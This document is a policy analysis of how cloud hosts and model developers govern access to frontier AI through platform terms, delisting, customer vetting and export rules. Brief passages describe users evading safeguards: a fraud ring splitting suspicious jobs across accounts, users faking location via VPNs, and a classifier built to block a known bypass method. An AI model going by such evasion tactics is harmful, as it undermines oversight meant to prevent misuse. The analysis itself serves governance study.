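According to Ansari, Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models make control at the cloud partly obsolete. If people can run such models efficiently on many kinds of hardware, they no longer have to go through a few cloud providers, and rules aimed only at the largest providers leave the rest ungoverned. Gomes, whom Ansari also cites, adds that restricting open-weight models without governing hardware just moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari concludes from this and related work that control through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient.

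The hosts' customers may move toward open models anyway. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that more and more companies are interested in them, according to the Chinese business report *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). Amazon gains if those companies run the models on its servers, and it keeps some control over the companies that do.

The strength of the argument depends on the lag between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is six months and that a closed model becomes able to plan a certain kind of cyberattack in January. A host that refuses an attacker in January keeps the capability from him until July. If the host doesn't notice him until May, refusing him keeps the capability from him for only two months. After July, refusing him does little beyond making him spend time and money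 setting up the open-weight model, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

So the denial lasts for whatever remains of the lag when the host acts. Slow detection and a shorter lag both reduce the benefit. If the lag fell to three months, the host in this example would already be too late in May.

The attacker's one lasting disadvantage is that he stays six months behind the best models for as long as the lag holds. This may matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because defenders with the newer model can look for flaws and fix them before he is able to find them. The delay helps less against biological weapons, since a method that works in January will probably still work in July. In that case, it is useful mainly if someone uses the time to work on vaccines, detection or controls on materials.

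Defenders of platform control can reply that the most dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models. While a capability is new and defences against it are least ready, outsiders can get it only through the developer or a host, unless they steal the weights. Access is also likely to be most restricted during this period, as with the Mythos models.

This reply seems right, but it supports only a temporary barrier, and it depends on closed developers staying ahead in the capabilities that matter. The lag on general tests may be a poor guide to the lag in those capabilities. An open-weight developer that trained its model to find software flaws could be a year behind overall but only weeks behind in that skill. Another could match closed developers on general tests but be far behind in biology because it left the dangerous material out of its training data.

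If open-weight developers catch up partly through distillation, which means training on the outputs of closed models, a host that detects and stops it may lengthen their lag behind closed models. Platform controls would then also affect people who never use a platform.

### What a delisting would cost a developer

The access routes that bypass a host also determine how much pressure it can put on a developer. Everything except the 48% in the following example is an assumption.

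Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft each account for a third of that share, or 16% of Anthropic's sales, and one of them removes Claude from its catalogue. If customers who account for three quarters of the affected spending move to another host or to direct access, Anthropic recovers 12 of the 16 points, for a net loss of 4% of its sales.

Now suppose all three platforms remove Claude, leaving direct access as the only way to get it, and only half of the customers switch. Anthropic loses 48% at first and 24% permanently.

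| | Sales lost at first | Customers who move | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host delists | 16% | Three quarters | 4% |
| All three delist | 48% | Half | 24% |

Anthropic loses 4% if one host delists it and 24% if three do so together. Three independent losses of 4% would total only 12%. The other 12 points arise because customers turned away by one host can no longer switch to the other two.

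The hosts' fees further weaken a delisting by a single host. If a host keeps 16 cents of each dollar, its 16 points of sales bring Anthropic about 13.4 points. If the customers who leave all switch to direct access, Anthropic keeps their full 12 points and loses only about 1.4. With a fee of 25 cents, it would lose nothing.

The fee may already be higher than that. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's payments to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales if the three hosts received all of it, though other partners may have received some. After a delisting, Anthropic might also have to pay for computing that the host's fee used to cover, so these figures don't show that a developer could profit from one. But a threat by one host to stop selling a popular model may worry the developer much less than one would expect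 from the 16%.

It might even worry the host more. A host that delists Claude while the others keep it gives up its fees on those sales and loses some customers to its rivals. Each host therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all three believe the developer has broken a serious safety commitment. A regulator's order binding all three at once would remove that reason.

Joint action matters in a different way against customers who misuse a model. A developer loses more with each platform that acts against it, but a fraud ring needs only one account, so closing two platforms out of three may barely inconvenience it. The developer has wider reach against such customers because it doesn't need each platform to reach the same decision separately. Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra told ITPro that when Anthropic was ordered in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals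 from its top models, it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone.

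## Platform terms as safety rules

When a host cuts off a customer without a government order, its authority comes from the contract the customer accepted. These contracts can contain safety rules. For example, the AWS service terms (2026) bar police departments from using the face-comparison feature of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. A police force that ignored the ban might not break any law, but AWS could still stop serving it.

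Providers can change their rules without anyone signing a new contract. AWS's customers agree to follow its current technical documentation, so AWS can give them a new duty by editing a help page. Microsoft generally keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription, but its customers must always follow the latest version of its AI code of conduct, and Microsoft can add a ban to that code at any time. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law has changed.

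Usually, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a fraud ring uses Claude on Bedrock to write scam messages, it breaks its agreements with AWS and Anthropic, but the people it cheats generally have no rights under either. AWS and Anthropic don't have to act either. The hosts' terms mostly allow enforcement without requiring it. AWS "may" run abuse detection and "may" suspend access, Microsoft "may" run classifiers, and Google Cloud's employees "may" assess flagged prompts.

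### The terms compared

A Bedrock customer who uses Claude has two contracts, one with AWS and one with Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a page that collects developers' terms, names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock and sets out Anthropic's agreement with the customer. This confirms Reuters's report that Anthropic contracts directly with its cloud customers, including those on Bedrock. AWS sells OpenAI's open-weight models itself, with OpenAI's licence and usage policy attached.

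Anthropic's commercial terms also govern Claude on Google's platform. Microsoft applies its own code of conduct to the models in its Azure OpenAI Service. It leaves the terms for "Non-Microsoft Products" to the publisher and the customer and accepts no responsibility, even when the charges appear on Microsoft's bill. Claude in Foundry is probably one of these products, since Anthropic sells it.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
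|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | AWS's policies plus the developer's | Microsoft's policies for OpenAI's models; Anthropic's terms for Claude | Google's policies plus Anthropic's terms for Claude |
| Who may investigate | AWS; Anthropic may question Claude customers | Microsoft for OpenAI's models; Anthropic for Claude | Google; Anthropic may question Claude customers |
| Who may suspend | AWS; Anthropic has a contractual right for Claude | Microsoft; also Anthropic for Claude | Google; Anthropic has a contractual right for Claude |
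| Notice before suspension | Two business days for some content; otherwise no fixed period | "Reasonable" notice, unless Microsoft thinks the case is urgent | No fixed period in the abuse rules; Google may contact the customer first |
| Customer's own users | Customer must not let them break the rules | Same, and customer must build certain controls | Anthropic's terms cover users of Claude |

**Forbidden uses.** AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) bans a short list of uses, including intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking, harm to minors and letting a weapon kill without human authorisation. Microsoft's code of conduct is much longer. It covers specific matters such as romantic chatbots and facial recognition on police body cameras, but it also bans any use that can harm "individuals, organizations, or society", which could apply to almost anything.

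Neither list names biological weapons, one of the main dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. The general bans on causing harm would presumably cover them, and AWS also has a separate acceptable use policy. But Anthropic's usage policy names them, so a Claude customer gets the clearest rule from the developer.

AWS applies its AI policy to other developers' models as well as its own, so a Bedrock customer can't use a model for anything that either AWS or the developer forbids. AWS tells public-sector customers to check the developer's policy before they build anything, because some bans are absolute while others have exceptions that only the developer can grant. If Anthropic granted an exception for a police project, AWS's own bans would still apply.

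Anthropic and Microsoft each rank some of their own documents. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the rules for a particular service override the company's general ones. Microsoft gives its data protection addendum priority over every other term in the customer's agreement. A Microsoft investigator therefore presumably needs permission under the data terms to read a customer's text, even if the customer clearly seems to have broken the safety terms.

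AWS can ask customers for information about their content, and for copies of their applications, to check whether they are complying with its terms. Anthropic can ask Claude customers to verify who they are and what they are doing. The two companies can tell each other less about a Bedrock customer. AWS may give a developer information about how a customer uses the developer's model, but not the content. For example, Anthropic might learn that a customer's traffic had tripled, but not what the customer was asking.

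In August 2026, Google's terms allowed more data sharing. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's platform, customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and responses for abuse monitoring. Google keeps all traffic to these models for up to 30 days, as it does for every model it classes as "Advanced AI".

AWS's most precise promise is that a customer whose content breaks its terms has two business days after notice to remove it before AWS does so or suspends the service. AWS can act immediately if the content is illegal, threatens its services or is the subject of a government order.

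This procedure works better for a web page, which the customer can take down, than for a prompt that a model has already answered. AWS mentions no notice period for suspensions from Bedrock, so it is probably free to act against the fraud ring within minutes.

Microsoft's terms are less consistent. In its product terms, Microsoft promises to suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and to limit access to AI services only when it has a reasonable basis to suspect a breach. But its code of conduct lets it withdraw access at its "sole discretion". A customer challenging a suspension would rely on the product terms, and Microsoft would probably rely on the code.

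Anthropic promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension. It also excludes liability for the customer's losses, so a software vendor suspended by mistake would have difficulty getting compensation for lost business.

### Rules for the customer's own users

A flow-down term requires a party to one contract to include a rule from it in its contracts with others. Few of the platforms' terms strictly do this. More often, they make the vendor responsible for its users and let it decide how to control them. AWS forbids customers to "facilitate or allow" banned uses. Anthropic can suspend a vendor if any of the vendor's users breaks the usage policy. The vendor must also defend Anthropic against lawsuits over that misuse, with no cap on the cost.

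The vendor from the earlier example therefore has a strong reason to put matching rules into its contract with the insurer. If it leaves them out, AWS and Anthropic can pursue only the vendor, not the claims handler. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, consider downstream companies, which build on other companies' models, essential to governance, but would begin with voluntary guidance and duties on companies further up the chain. Platform terms can reach downstream companies without a new law.

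Microsoft comes closest to a real flow-down term in its rules on synthetic voices. A company that lets outside users make voice models must either display the rules to them prominently or have them accept the rules as binding terms. These rules include that users may copy only their own voices and can lose access immediately for violations. Similarly, when a reseller signs Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the rules on using the most capable models become rules on reselling them.

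Microsoft also requires customers to build controls into their products that detect fraudulent accounts, properly authenticate users and let people report abuse. These controls may do more for safety than another contract clause, because a user such as a claims handler has to log in but will probably never read the contract.

The hosts also offer legal protection as a reward for leaving safety systems on. Microsoft defends customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but only if they have not disabled its filters or other safety systems. AWS sets a similar condition for protecting users of its own models. A customer can lose the protection even if they switch off a filter for a reason unrelated to copyright.

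### What host and developer can demand of each other

The published terms are contracts with customers, so they are unlikely to include duties that a developer owes to a host. None of them seems to let a host require a developer to keep its safety commitments. AWS can discontinue the Claude Platform on AWS at any time, with notice where practicable. It could use that power to pressure Anthropic, but the power does not entitle AWS to see Anthropic's test results or demand a particular safeguard.

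The evidence of developers' rights over hosts is better. Twelve Labs, which makes video models, states in its licence for Bedrock customers that it "may require that AWS suspend" their access if they misuse its service. AWS is not a party to that licence, so Twelve Labs must be relying on a separate agreement with AWS. Anthropic's Bedrock terms give it a right to suspend customers but don't specify how it would make AWS do so. On Google's platform, customers must share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic because Anthropic requires it, which suggests that Anthropic can also make demands of Google.

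The hosts' published terms do not include their agreements with model developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from those terms whether AWS must install a safeguard that Anthropic requests, how quickly it must do so, or what Anthropic can do if it refuses. They also cannot tell whether a host has a right to inspect a developer's safety tests. Anthropic's share sale may reveal some of this, because US rules generally require companies to file their most important contracts. But the rules also let companies black out sensitive terms, which might include safety clauses.

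Customers can at least see how the companies limit their responsibility. Microsoft accepts no responsibility for other companies' products. In an archived edition of its service terms, Anthropic required customers to acknowledge that it was not responsible for Bedrock or Google's platform.

### A new safeguard on a host's servers

Suppose Anthropic tests a Claude model already on sale and finds that it gives more help with biological weapons than expected. Suppose also that Anthropic's safety framework then calls for a new classifier that blocks dangerous answers before users see them. Anthropic can install the classifier itself for direct customers and in Foundry, where it operates the service.

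On Bedrock, the classifier has to run on AWS's servers, which Anthropic cannot access. The framework is Anthropic's policy for its own conduct, and publishing it does not bind AWS. AWS's service terms also do not require it to enforce a developer's policies. Any duty AWS has to install the classifier is in its private agreement with Anthropic.

If AWS agrees to add a classifier, customers are a small obstacle because they have already agreed to follow AWS's documentation. AWS installs the classifier and updates that documentation. A safeguard that involved storing prompts would take more work, because the vendor would have to check whether its promises to the insurer allowed it. On Google's platform, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept the safety addendum once for each project before anyone can enable an Advanced AI model in that project.

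Suppose instead that AWS wants three weeks to test the classifier. Anthropic's contract with the customers is not much help. Anthropic can suspend customers if they or their users break its rules, if serving them becomes illegal, or if there is "a risk to or attack on" its services. The customers have done nothing wrong, and the last ground seems to cover threats to the service more than threats to the public. Anthropic can also end the agreements without giving a reason, but only after 30 days, and AWS would have finished its tests by then. AWS would probably have to carry out any suspension anyway.

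Anthropic could retrain the model to refuse the dangerous requests and send AWS the new version, but AWS would still have to load it and withdraw the old one. Until then, anyone who wanted the dangerous answers would have a reason to choose Bedrock over direct access.

Anthropic got cloud hosts to adopt a safeguard on their own servers when it demanded human review of Fable 5 traffic. AWS keeps the review in-house, whereas Google's terms in August required sharing with Anthropic. AWS also plans to let the large customers it has temporarily exempted from retention hold their own encryption keys and store the retained text themselves.

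Anthropic was in a strong position over Fable 5 because the model was new and hosts could sell it only if Anthropic supplied it. Anthropic would be in a weaker position in the classifier example, because AWS would already have a copy of the model and many customers would have built products on it. The private agreement matters most then, because Anthropic could no longer make the safeguard a condition of supplying the model.

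### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a review with an outside law firm and said its standard terms prohibited storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

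On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions for a unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Smith, the reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not read the customer's data.

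The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct forbids customers to use its AI services for unlawful surveillance, or for ongoing surveillance of a person using personal data without that person's valid consent. This rule has no exception for governments, although a nearby clause on inferring sensitive information about people has one.

The code does not cover ordinary storage, so Microsoft would have needed a more general rule for that, such as the bans on illegal use and on violating others' rights in its current acceptable use policy. Disabling particular subscriptions also fits Microsoft's promise to suspend no more than necessary.

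The unit may have lost little. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead. Microsoft could keep the unit off Microsoft's servers but could not control where the recordings went.

### Whether hosts enforce their terms without outside pressure

The Israeli case gives critics good reason to say that hosts enforce their terms only when journalists or governments complain. In May 2025, Microsoft published an earlier review that it said had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or AI code. The main change over the next four months was the reporting. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had used information Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments.

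Microsoft has also acted without any known press complaint. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, it said it had discovered in July 2024 that people were using stolen customer credentials to produce harmful content with its Azure OpenAI Service. It revoked their access and sued them. They were not paying customers, and the real customers were victims, so Microsoft had little to lose by acting. This makes the case a much easier test of a host's willingness to enforce its terms than cutting off a defence ministry.

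Known cases are also a misleading guide to how often hosts act. A suspension that follows a newspaper investigation is public from the start, but there may be no public record when AWS emails a small customer and then suspends it. Published suspension figures would help here too, if they showed how many cases began with the hosts' own classifiers and how many with a complaint, a news report or a government request.

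The objection seems weakest for crude abuse by small accounts, which software can catch easily, and strongest for large customers. Google's terms are one reason to think so. For ordinary models, Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers with a master agreement, who are presumably its larger ones. In July 2026 Google Cloud clarified its partner terms on abuse by customers who are not on its standard terms, which may narrow the gap. Where the exemption still applies, Google has no stored prompts to examine and is more likely to learn of serious misuse from someone outside the company.

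## Customer vetting and who may use which model

The terms of use apply only once a customer has an account, but hosts and developers can also decide who gets an account and which models that account can use. Customer vetting means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do, before or during access. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC.

Vetting combines several checks that differ in cost and reliability, and a customer can easily pass one and fail another. Checking a company's registration, for example, does not show which of its employees will prompt the model.

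### Five questions about a customer

Suppose the fraud ring from the earlier examples has lost its account and applies for a new one. The host can most easily check who pays, because it needs a working card or bank account anyway. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) reports that when the US Department of Commerce asked in 2021 what cloud companies collect from new customers, commenters described no common standard but said that an email address and a payment method were normal. A payment check shows only that someone can pay, even if the card is genuine, and the ring can get past it with a stolen card or a reseller's account.

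The host can also ask which legal entity is applying. It can check a company's registration number, address and directors against a public register, which may take minutes for a domestic company and much longer for a foreign one. But the ring can register a real company of its own, whose details would then match the register. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, suggested automatically reporting unknown customers who suddenly start using AI computing. That would catch some shell companies, but it would also flag many start-ups.

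Finding out who owns the company is harder. The host may have to trace shares through several countries, some of which don't publish owners' names. A thorough search can take days and need a lawyer. Owners can also hide behind nominees, who hold shares for them, or keep each stake just below the size that triggers a check.

Users' nationality is even harder to establish, because usually only the customer knows it. The vendor in the earlier example would have to ask the insurer, and the insurer would have to examine its employees' passports. Hosts can more easily check location from a request's internet address, but location doesn't establish nationality, since a Chinese citizen may work in Ohio. Users can also easily fake their location. RTÉ reports that some people in China use ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere. When the US government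 barred foreign nationals from two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Finally, a host needs to know what the customer does with the model. Asking on a form is cheap, but a fraud ring will describe itself as a marketing agency. The host can instead monitor requests for as long as the account exists, but this costs money and intrudes on customers' privacy. The ring can still split a suspicious job into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

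Only this last question is directly about misuse. The other four are useful mainly because customers with certain payers, owners or nationalities may be more likely to misuse a model, or because a government has barred them whatever their intentions. They also help when a request could be either good or bad. For example, a bank's security team and a criminal may send identical prompts asking a model to find flaws in the same software, and the host can tell them apart only if it knows who they are.

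### Borrowing the banks' rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to vet their largest customers. The idea comes from banking. US banks must identify their customers and those customers' ultimate owners, keep monitoring them, look more closely at risky ones, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit.

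Under the proposal, the government would set a threshold for the total computing a customer could use before the checks applied, starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. The provider would calculate each customer's total from the chip hours billed. The provider might get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and it would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

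A customer would provide its proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors and board members. For each key employee and ultimate owner, it would supply a date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The provider would verify these against official registers, ask for the general purpose of the work, and watch for changes, such as signs that a customer was training a model after saying it would run one. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's best models need.

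Egan and Heim argued that this would give the government finer control than restricting chip exports, because nobody can recall a chip from abroad but a cloud company can cut off a remote user's access at any time. They also expected it to impose little burden. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would reach the threshold, and those customers would be used to dealing with sales teams and lawyers.

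The high threshold also limits what the proposal can do about misuse. For example, AWS would have to vet Anthropic, but not a fraud ring that buys access to Claude. Egan and Heim deliberately left model use for later work, and a computing threshold wouldn't work there because misuse can take very little computing.

The history of the bank rules suggests that vetting depends heavily on enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expected developers to split training runs in the same way. They wanted providers to share information to detect this,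 but warned that US competition law might restrict what rivals can tell each other.

Shell companies have also caused difficulties for FinCEN. Egan and Heim hoped a new rule would help by requiring companies registered in the US to name anyone who controlled them or owned at least 25%. The rule took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so hosts can't rely on it for domestic shell companies.

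Clouds should be easier to supervise than banks in one respect, because there are fewer of them. The newsletter Interconnected counted more than 4,000 banks in the US but only a handful of clouds that mattered for AI, most of which already met strict requirements because they served banks. It also raised the concern that new rules would strengthen the largest clouds against smaller competitors, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea of such rules.

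The cost of vetting customers is a reason for caution. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion to comply with financial crime rules in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. A host with few customers who train models would spend very little by comparison, but a host that had to trace the owners of every small business on its platform might not.

The comparison with banks works well for checking identity and ownership, since shell companies pose much the same problem for banks and cloud providers. It works less well for monitoring activity, because banks monitor amounts, dates and recipients, which software can sort fairly easily. A cloud provider that monitors prompts has to judge what a user means, and often what they intend to do with the answer.

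### Proposed rules and their status

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have put part of this into law. It would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to ask every customer some questions, because they can't otherwise know which ones are foreign.

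Commerce was responding to attackers who rented American servers and quickly moved from one to another. It noted that foreign resellers might not record their customers' identities, which made the attackers harder for investigators to find. It also proposed giving itself the power to order providers to restrict particular foreign customers or whole countries. Fist explains in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that providers would have had 180 days to comply with such an order, which could have left a known attacker with an account for months.

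Some commenters thought that skilled attackers would get around any identity check. Fist pointed out that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford fake identification and shell companies. The cloud industry worried more about the burden. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group, wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about their models when reporting training runs (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). Relying on these statements would cost providers little, but it would mostly identify training runs by honest customers.

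The rule applied to infrastructure, which the order behind it defined as services on which customers can run software they choose. A ready-made model on Bedrock probably falls outside that definition. But Bedrock customers have ordinary AWS accounts, so if AWS had checked foreign customers when they opened those accounts, it would have identified many Bedrock customers too.

Commerce doesn't seem to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The rule is also missing from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of the department's plans, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, though that covers only rules that affect trade. The section on training reports relied on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which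 the government has revoked. The identity checks relied on an order President Trump signed in January 2021.

California came closer to a law when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Most of it dealt with developers, but it also gave duties to operators of large computing clusters whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. An operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

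SB 1047 would also have required cluster operators to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. This would have legally made cloud companies enforcement points against developers. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, left out the duties on cluster operators.

Congress has focused on China's ability to rent chips that it can't buy. For years, Commerce's advice to cloud companies was fairly permissive. The law firm Latham & Watkins quotes an official opinion that software isn't exported when people use it in the cloud without downloading it. The opinion addressed one company's situation, but by its reasoning, a foreign customer who used a model through a cloud platform received no export.

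The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to remote use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out that the law might not affect every cloud service, because the House text would require Commerce to decide first that a particular use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

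The Senate's version is narrower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, finds that it covers a company that rents bare hardware to train a model, but not the same company if it trains on a managed platform, and recommends closing this gap. The bill was still in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). By 18 November, Commerce had issued its own regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026).

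Two other bills deal more directly with what cloud companies know about their customers. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), drafted in January, would make infrastructure providers verify foreign customers' identities to find out whether certain foreign entities were training models in US data centres. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

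Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed identity checks for cloud customers. But almost all of these measures concern who can use American chips, mainly for training. None of the proposed identity checks would clearly require a host to identify users of Claude or GPT. For now, whether hosts do so depends mostly on the companies' own rules.

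### Who approves the customer in practice

Anthropic already refused to sell in some places, including China, but firms from those places were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Its main ownership rule, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), bars organisations controlled by owners in those places, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists the main countries affected.

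Checking ownership can be complicated. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm. The ban's wording about control probably covers the software firm, because the Chinese company controls it through the holding company, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 36%. Someone who looked only at the largest shareholder would miss a firm in which three Chinese companies each held 20%.

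*Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (Semafor, 2025) reports that an Anthropic executive discussed the ban's commercial cost with the Financial Times. It calls the ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China in this way. Because the ban means giving up paying customers, it is better evidence of a company's willingness to enforce its rules than Microsoft's action against people using stolen credentials.

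The ban also applies to customers who buy through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention cloud hosts or specify who checks those customers. On the Claude Platform on AWS, a Singapore subsidiary could fill in Anthropic's sign-up form truthfully without revealing its Chinese parent.

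AWS holds the customer's details on Bedrock, so Anthropic would need a reason to suspect a customer before using its right to demand proof of identity. The ban on customers with disqualifying owners therefore probably depends on AWS's checks or on customers excluding themselves. AWS may also sell the same customer storage, databases and other services, which gives it less reason to look for such an owner.

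Anthropic is far more selective about who can use Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 at release, for defensive cybersecurity. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest cyber models. Anthropic has also announced that it is extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

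Here the developer chooses the customers and the host carries out its choice. A customer that passed Bedrock's verification for the Mythos models would presumably still need Anthropic's approval to become a Glasswing partner. The US government has also influenced access. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with government approval, and coordinated with the government on access for the rest.

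Amazon, Microsoft and Google are Glasswing partners, so each has access to a restricted model that most of its cloud customers can't use. This access could give their security businesses an advantage.

In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that approves customers for its restricted cyber features. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply for an invitation. OpenAI also monitored requests, so most users did not have to verify their identity unless their requests looked like a possible attack, in which case OpenAI could send them to a less capable model until they did.

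AWS runs OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, so OpenAI's approval of a customer can't by itself change what that customer gets there. AWS would have to recognise the approval and adjust the safeguards for that account.

For advanced partner models, Google requires a representative of the customer to accept a safety addendum, which is a much weaker kind of vetting. It makes someone with authority agree to the rules, and may help Google show later that the customer knew them. But it doesn't establish whether the customer is trustworthy, since the director of a shell company could also accept the addendum.

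| Restriction | Who sets it | Who admits the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership ban, where Anthropic runs Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic, though a host may open the billing account |
| Ownership ban, where a host runs Claude | Anthropic | The host; Anthropic can demand proof of identity |
| Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic, with US government approval for some access in June 2026; hosts switch on access on their own platforms |
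| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google's addendum for advanced partner models | Google, with Anthropic's conditions for some Claude models | The customer's own representative, by accepting the terms |

Developers make the strictest decisions about who may use a model. When a model seems seriously dangerous, they have preferred to choose the customers themselves, and hosts mainly supply the billing records and the means of switching access on or off. This weakens the argument that hosts are the natural gatekeepers because they know the customers.

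### The arithmetic of screening

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, 20 of them malicious, and its check catches 90% of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 18 malicious customers and about 1,000 legitimate ones. The 90% and 1% rates are assumptions, and probably optimistic for a check that a fraudster can prepare for.

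The check catches 18 of the 20 malicious customers. It also flags 1% of the 99,980 legitimate customers, or about 1,000. Only 18 of the roughly 1,018 flagged customers are malicious, so a host that suspended everyone flagged would cut off about 56 legitimate customers for each malicious one.

The host could have its staff investigate instead. At half an hour per case, the list would take one person about three months, which is little work for a hyperscaler. Half an hour is enough to read a website and a few invoices, but not to trace ownership through three countries.

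Even if the check caught all 20 malicious customers, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 5,500 legitimate customers.

A second check can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it had the same error rates and the host applied it only to the flagged customers, about 16 malicious and 10 legitimate customers would remain flagged. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a shell company with excellent paperwork may pass both a registration check and an ownership check, and a legitimate company from a country with poor records may fail both. Combining an identity check with a check of the customer's activity is more promising, because what a customer types into the model doesn't depend on the quality of its paperwork.

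Developers face the same trade-off when they screen requests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known method of bypassing its safeguards in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, but did not give a rate. Both rates are needed to judge the classifier, and the false flags probably affect far more people. Anthropic reduces the harm by passing blocked requests to an older model, so a programmer gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none.

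Trusted access reduces the number of customers being checked. If a host offers its most dangerous model to only 1,000 of its customers and applies the same check to them, the result depends on which customers it admits.

| Group | Malicious customers | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 customers | 20 | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 customers, same mix | 0.2 on average | 0.18 | About 10 | 1.8% |
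| 1,000 customers, including half of the malicious ones | 10 | 9 | About 10 | 48% |

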